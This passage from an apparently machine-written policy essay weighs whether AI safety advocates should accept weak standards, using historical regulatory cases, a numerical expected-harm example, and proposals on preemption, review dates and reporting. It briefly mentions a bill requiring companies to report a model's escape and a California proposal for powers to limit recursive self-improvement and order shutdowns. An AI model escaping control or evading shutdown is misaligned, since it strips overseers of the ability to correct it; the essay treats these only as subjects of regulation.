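| EU AI Act, 2024 | Strict | High-risk rules delayed, general-purpose rules kept | 2 years | Late technical standards and lobbying |

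The Montreal Protocol and the state AI laws tightened fastest. In both cases, people outside the industry could make the standard stricter without its agreement. The Protocol's members could lower the limits for everyone by a large majority vote, and legislators in Illinois could follow California's law and add audits without asking Congress. Egg producers and AI companies controlled revisions to their own standards and mostly added requirements they could meet at low cost.

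American reformers often made progress by bypassing a weak standard. Californians voted on hen welfare while the egg producers' programme was still running, and the states' chemical laws eventually led the industry to negotiate in Washington. A weak standard did less damage where reformers could still bypass it.

Outside measurements helped only where somebody could act on them. Official emissions figures showed that European carmakers would miss their target, and the Commission could respond with a bill. The FTC's surveys of websites showed equally serious failures, but the agency could only ask Congress for a law.

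Cost explains much of the remaining difference between standards that tightened and standards that loosened. Governments phased out CFCs as substitutes became available, and egg producers stopped starving hens to make them moult once they had another method. Standards loosened when competition made compliance more expensive, as it did for European carmakers facing Chinese rivals and for Anthropic facing other AI companies.

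Some cases don't fit this account well. The EU's carbon dioxide law had fines, published figures for each company and targets fixed years ahead, yet governments are weakening it. The chemicals law was binding from the start and took much longer to improve than Responsible Care, which was voluntary. So legal force alone doesn't predict whether a standard will tighten.

Eight cases are also too few to support a statistical rule, and they are not a random sample. They are well known because people fought over them. A weak standard that solved a small problem without dispute would probably have attracted less attention.

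### A worked example

Whether to accept a weak standard depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it reduces the chance of a strong one later. An example with illustrative numbers shows how to weigh the two.

Suppose a strong standard would prevent 10 units of harm a year and a weak one would prevent 2. If advocates wait, the strong standard has a 20% chance of passing at the start of each year. Once passed, it takes effect immediately and stays in force. If they adopt the weak standard first, they prevent 2 units of harm a year until the strong one replaces it, but the strong standard's yearly chance of passing may fall.

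Let r be the chance that the strong standard fails to pass in a given year after a weak start. The expected harm prevented in year t is:

waiting = 10 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ)

weak start = 10 × (1 − rᵗ) + 2 × rᵗ

Advocates who wait can expect to prevent 23.1 units over five years: 2.0 in the first year, then 3.6, 4.9, 5.9 and 6.7. Starting with a weak standard raises the total to 28.5 if the yearly chance of getting a strong one stays at 20%, but lowers it to 20.5 if that chance falls to 10%.

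| Strategy and yearly chance of the strong standard | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, 20% | 5.6 | 23.1 | 64.3 |
| Weak start, 20% | 8.5 | 28.5 | 71.4 |
| Weak start, 15% | 7.4 | 24.8 | 63.6 |
| Weak start, 10% | 6.3 | 20.5 | 53.1 |
| Weak start, 5% | 5.2 | 15.6 | 39.0 |
| Weak start, 0% | 4.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Chance at which the two strategies tie | 7% | 13% | 15% |

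Over five years, starting with a weak standard is better than waiting unless it cuts the yearly chance of passing a strong one from 20% to below about 13%. Judging by experiments on forestalling, the drop could be about that large. In one experiment, considering an easier policy first lowered support for a carbon tax from 61% to 43%. If the chance of passing a law fell in the same proportion, it would drop to about 14%. But legislatures do not follow polls that closely, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

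A weak standard that prevents no harm is worse than waiting if it lowers the chance of a strong one at all. Many disclosure laws prevent almost no harm directly, because publishing a safety framework does not itself make a model safer. The case for them depends mainly on whether they make a strong law more likely or better. If a disclosure law prevented no harm itself but raised the yearly chance of a strong law from 20% to 25%, the total harm prevented over five years would rise from 23.1 to 27.1.

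The choice also depends heavily on how likely the strong standard is to pass. If it has only a 5% chance each year, starting with the weak standard is better over five years even if doing so eliminates that chance. If it has a 50% chance each year, starting weak is worse once it lowers that chance below about 44%. Advocates should therefore be most wary of a weak bill when a strong one is close to passing.

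### Short timelines and irreversible harm

The less time there is, the more the weak standard can reduce the yearly chance of getting the strong one and still be better than waiting. Over two years, it is better unless that chance falls below about 7%, because the strong standard would probably not have arrived by then. Over one year, it is at least as good as waiting, since waiting prevents 2 units on average and the weak standard prevents 2 for certain.

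*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks there is roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues as it is. Anyone who shares that view might conclude from the example that advocates should accept any standard they can get.

But the example adds up harm year by year, and harm from the worst AI risks may not build up that way. Suppose that in the third year a company builds a model that will cause a catastrophe unless the strong standard is in force. Advocates who waited for the strong standard have a 49% chance of getting it by then. If they had taken the weak standard and the yearly chance of getting the strong one had fallen to 13%, they would have a 34% chance, even though the two strategies prevent about the same total harm over five years.

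If the dangerous model arrives in the first year, waiting has a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe and the weak start has 13%, so a short timeline no longer favours the weak start. But if the weak standard itself had a one-in-five chance of stopping the model, the weak start would have a 30% chance of preventing a first-year catastrophe, against 20% for waiting. People who expect superintelligence equally soon can therefore disagree about a weak bill because they disagree about whether it would do anything in the worst case. Dickens thinks mandatory tests probably would not.

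A weak law could still help in a crisis if it gave officials authority and staff before they needed them. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that without legislation the government will keep improvising in this way, and that it cannot build the necessary expertise within months.

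States may be able to act faster than Congress. On 18 November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom called for California to have the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature on the proposals from January, according to Hashim and colleagues. If legislators agree in 2027, California will have moved from a disclosure law to emergency powers in about two years, though a federal ceiling could prevent that.

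### Campaign time, delays and learning

The example leaves out the work of passing even a weak bill. Suppose advocates spend the first year on the weak standard and have no chance of passing the strong one until the second year, when the yearly chance returns to 20%. If the weak standard is in force throughout, the five-year total is 23.1, the same as for waiting, so losing one year of campaigning for the strong standard cancels the whole benefit of the weak one. The exact tie depends on the figures chosen, but it gives a rough idea of how much a lost year can matter.

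Delays in the strong standard, by contrast, favor adopting the weak one now. If the strong standard takes a year to come into force after it passes, the five-year break-even falls from about 13% to about 9%, because the weak standard applies in the meantime. Such a delay is realistic, since Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage.

Learning can also favour an early start. If reports collected under the weak standard help legislators write a strong one that prevents 12 units a year instead of 10, the break-even falls to about 10%. But people can also learn while they wait, through research or by watching another country's law. Only what the weak standard adds to that learning counts in its favour, and the 1976 chemicals law added very little.

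The example also keeps the yearly chance constant, but in practice it can change quickly. Callander expects an industry's political power to grow with its sales, which would make a strong law harder to pass each year. An accident or an election can make one easier to pass. In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through an AI bill of their choosing before the new Congress met. A party that expects to have more power in January has good reason to wait a few weeks before accepting weak terms.

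### When advocates should push early

A weak standard is most attractive when nobody can pass a strong one soon. American negotiators were in this position in 1987, when holding out for deeper cuts in CFCs might have left them with no treaty. Campaigners who rejected Anthropic's draft AI bill in October 2026 were in a better position, because members of Congress were already working on stricter bills.

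The standard also has to do some good as first written. The egg producers' programme gave caged hens more space, which helped them whatever happened later, whereas the 1976 chemicals law produced little protection or information. Advocates should ask what a bill would prevent or reveal if nobody ever amended it.

Someone with the power to tighten a weak standard should monitor it. The European Commission did this for carmakers, but the FTC could not do it for American websites, so self-regulation was a much riskier first step for websites.

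Reformers also need another way to get stricter rules if the standard stops being tightened. California's voters got them for hens through a ballot measure. The federal bill that egg producers and the Humane Society backed would have required larger cages nationwide but barred states from going further. Accepting that bill would have made sense only for someone who thought few states would ever do so.

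Enough time for a second step is harder to guarantee. Of the regimes that tightened, only the Montreal Protocol and the state AI laws did so within five years. If dangerous models are two or three years away, advocates should judge a weak AI standard mainly by what its first version does, or insist that the next step start automatically.

Advocates should also consider what else they could do with their time. Supporting SB 53 and the RAISE Act required little sacrifice, as Dickens pointed out, because no stronger bill was competing with them. A coalition sacrifices much more if it has to abandon a strong bill to pass a weak one. The egg campaigners made some of that sacrifice when they dropped ballot measures in two states for a federal bill that never passed.

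Advocates who accept a weak bill should bargain hardest over its definitions. Later legislators often keep an earlier law's wording and numbers when they add new duties. Massachusetts adopted the industry's figure for floor space per hen, and legislators have repeatedly copied the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI models. A law with light duties that defines a dangerous incident well may be easier to build on than a stricter law that defines it badly.

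### How a first policy can prepare for a second

Climate researchers call the deliberate ordering of policies, so that early ones make later ones easier to adopt, policy sequencing. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, developed the idea using Germany and California. Their earlier report, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), identifies four barriers to strict policy:

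- Reducing emissions may cost too much.
- The groups that would lose may be better organised than the groups that would gain.
- Governments may lack the expertise or legal powers they need.
- Other places with laxer rules may attract the polluting industry.

In this model, the most restrictive barrier limits how strict a policy can be. A good first policy relaxes that barrier without making the others worse. The next policy can then be stricter, until another barrier limits it.

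German support for renewable electricity lowered two of these barriers. In 2000, solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. Germany guaranteed long-term prices, which gave manufacturers a protected market while they improved the technology and gave investors a reason to defend the policy. The government later raised its 2020 target for renewables from 20% to 30% of electricity and set a target of at least 80% for 2050. California lowered another barrier by building up its air pollution agency from the 1960s, so it had experienced staff when it began to regulate greenhouse gases.

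Pahle warned in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* that this progress is "by no means an automatism". An early policy can also create a new barrier. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewables industry, which had helped make the previous policy step possible, came to oppose stricter carbon pricing that would replace its own support.

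The researchers chose Germany and California because they were leaders, so these cases cannot show how often sequencing fails. The broader *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) covered the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. Its working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, found that every country with a national carbon price had adopted it late. This fits the theory, but governments might also adopt the easy policies first without those policies making the hard ones any easier. To show that sequencing worked, a researcher has to identify the barrier and explain how the first policy removed it.

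A more basic problem in applying this research to AI safety is that many of the successful first steps were subsidies, which create companies and workers who benefit from the policy. Montfort et al. (2023) describe sequencing largely as subsidies first and carbon pricing later. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) likewise advises governments to begin by building or converting interest groups that will support future policy. A weak safety standard, by contrast, imposes a small cost on AI companies and gives few people a new reason to defend it.

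Compulsory audits are a partial exception because they create a business for auditors, so Illinois may have started to build a group that favours further regulation. But Bullock points out that the AI companies will pay these auditors, who may compete to cause their customers the least trouble. An audit industry like this could oppose strict licensing of auditors, much as German renewables companies resisted a policy that threatened their business. Public funding or rules on auditors' independence would reduce that risk if they came before the industry was established.

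### Provisions that keep a weak standard open to tightening

A weak standard should set a minimum and let states or other authorities demand more. The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and leaves states some authority. California can ask for permission to set stricter limits on vehicle pollution, and other states can then copy them. Pahle and colleagues found that this process repeatedly led to stricter federal limits. But it depends on the federal government, and in 2025 Congress cancelled several of California's permissions, so a state is in a stronger position if it doesn't need permission.

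The main objection to a floor is that companies may have to meet different requirements in every state. Reformers also give up preemption as a bargaining chip, which mattered in 2016, when the chemical industry accepted a stronger law partly to get broader preemption. Accepting preemption can be sensible in exchange for a strong federal law, but it is much harder to justify for a weak one, because reformers lose the option of stricter state laws and gain little protection.

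Review dates, like those in the Montreal Protocol, spare reformers from having to get an issue back onto the agenda. But opponents can also use a review to loosen a standard, as they tried to do when the EPA's power to charge fees under the chemicals law was due to expire. Legislators can reduce this risk by stating the purpose of the review in advance and keeping the existing requirements in force if there is no agreement on new ones. The Protocol allows up to four years between reviews, which is probably too long for AI.

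If an agency has the power to amend a standard's details, each change doesn't need a new vote. California's SB 53 lacks a practical way to do this. Bullock notes that xAI complies with it by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that California cannot realistically make the company match its competitors. The federal draft of June 2026 would have let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of such documents. Anthropic's later draft gave the department no comparable power over evaluators. According to Hashim, Nat Purser of the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute responded that preempting state laws should at least bring "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

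Delegating power to an agency also has risks, because the agency can relax a requirement as easily as tighten it, the industry may come to control the agency, and courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. Legislators could allow only changes that tighten the standard, much as California's voters let the legislature amend their privacy law only to further its purpose. But then the agency could not easily correct a requirement that turned out to be pointless. The July FRONTIER Act's one-way clause on computing thresholds was worse because it allowed only loosening.

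An agency also needs a secure legal basis. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), from the Canary Institute, compares two American investigative bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress wrote into law, has investigated air crashes for nearly sixty years. The Cyber Safety Review Board was created under an executive order in 2022 and lasted three years before the government dissolved it in the middle of an investigation into a major telecoms breach. The objection to a permanent agency is that a bad one is also hard to remove, which is why Karnofsky suggested giving new institutes limited powers at first.

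Reporting duties supply the evidence for the next version of a standard. Researchers could test Responsible Care only because a separate law made factories report their emissions. For AI, the content of the reports matters as much as the duty to file them. The July FRONTIER Act would have required companies to report a model's escape even if it caused no harm. But the Canary Institute's analysis found that a report needed little more than the date, why the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use. The bill also gave the government no power to demand documents.

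Companies object that reports and audits can expose trade secrets. The technology trade group NetChoice raised this objection to the June draft, according to Roll Call. Legislators can partly address it by keeping some reports confidential, as long as the regulator can publish totals and general findings. It is harder to keep companies looking carefully for problems if they are punished for reporting them. Aviation regulators usually don't punish people who promptly and voluntarily report a near miss. An AI law could do the same for minor incidents, though the public might object if a company escaped punishment for a serious one.

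Any preemption should expire, so that the industry has to win a new vote to keep it. The Center for American Progress (2025) points to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access and had an expiry date. But Congress kept extending that law and made it permanent in 2016. Congress also barred certain state rules on credit reporting in 1996, set the bar to expire in 2004, and made it permanent in 2003 (Federal Register, 2025). By then businesses had years of experience with a single national rule and good reason to defend it.

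An expiry date is therefore useful but far from a guarantee, and its effect also depends on what else expires. The June 2026 draft would have ended preemption after three years, returning authority to the states, but Roll Call reports that the new federal regulator's powers would have ended at the same time. A better clause would end preemption but leave the federal duties in place, and would end preemption early if a court struck those duties down. The July FRONTIER Act did not link preemption to the survival of the federal duties, so a successful lawsuit could have left companies with neither federal nor state disclosure rules.

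Finally, a weak standard should not exempt existing products indefinitely. The chemicals law gave older chemicals an advantage over safer substitutes, and Pahle and colleagues note that exemptions for older sources of pollution are generally hard to reverse. An AI law that covered only models released after a certain date could leave dangerous older models in use, and companies might keep updating those models to avoid releasing new ones that the law would cover.

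Exemptions are hard to refuse because they win votes. By 2016, Germany had exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from at least part of the charge that paid for renewables. Many people think this kept energy-intensive industries from blocking the policy. Governments can sometimes withdraw such favours later. The EU gave power companies free permits when its carbon market began, then made them buy permits at auction in later phases. If reformers have to grant an exemption, they should put its end date in the original law. Companies replace AI models every few months, so keeping an exemption short would do the industry little harm.
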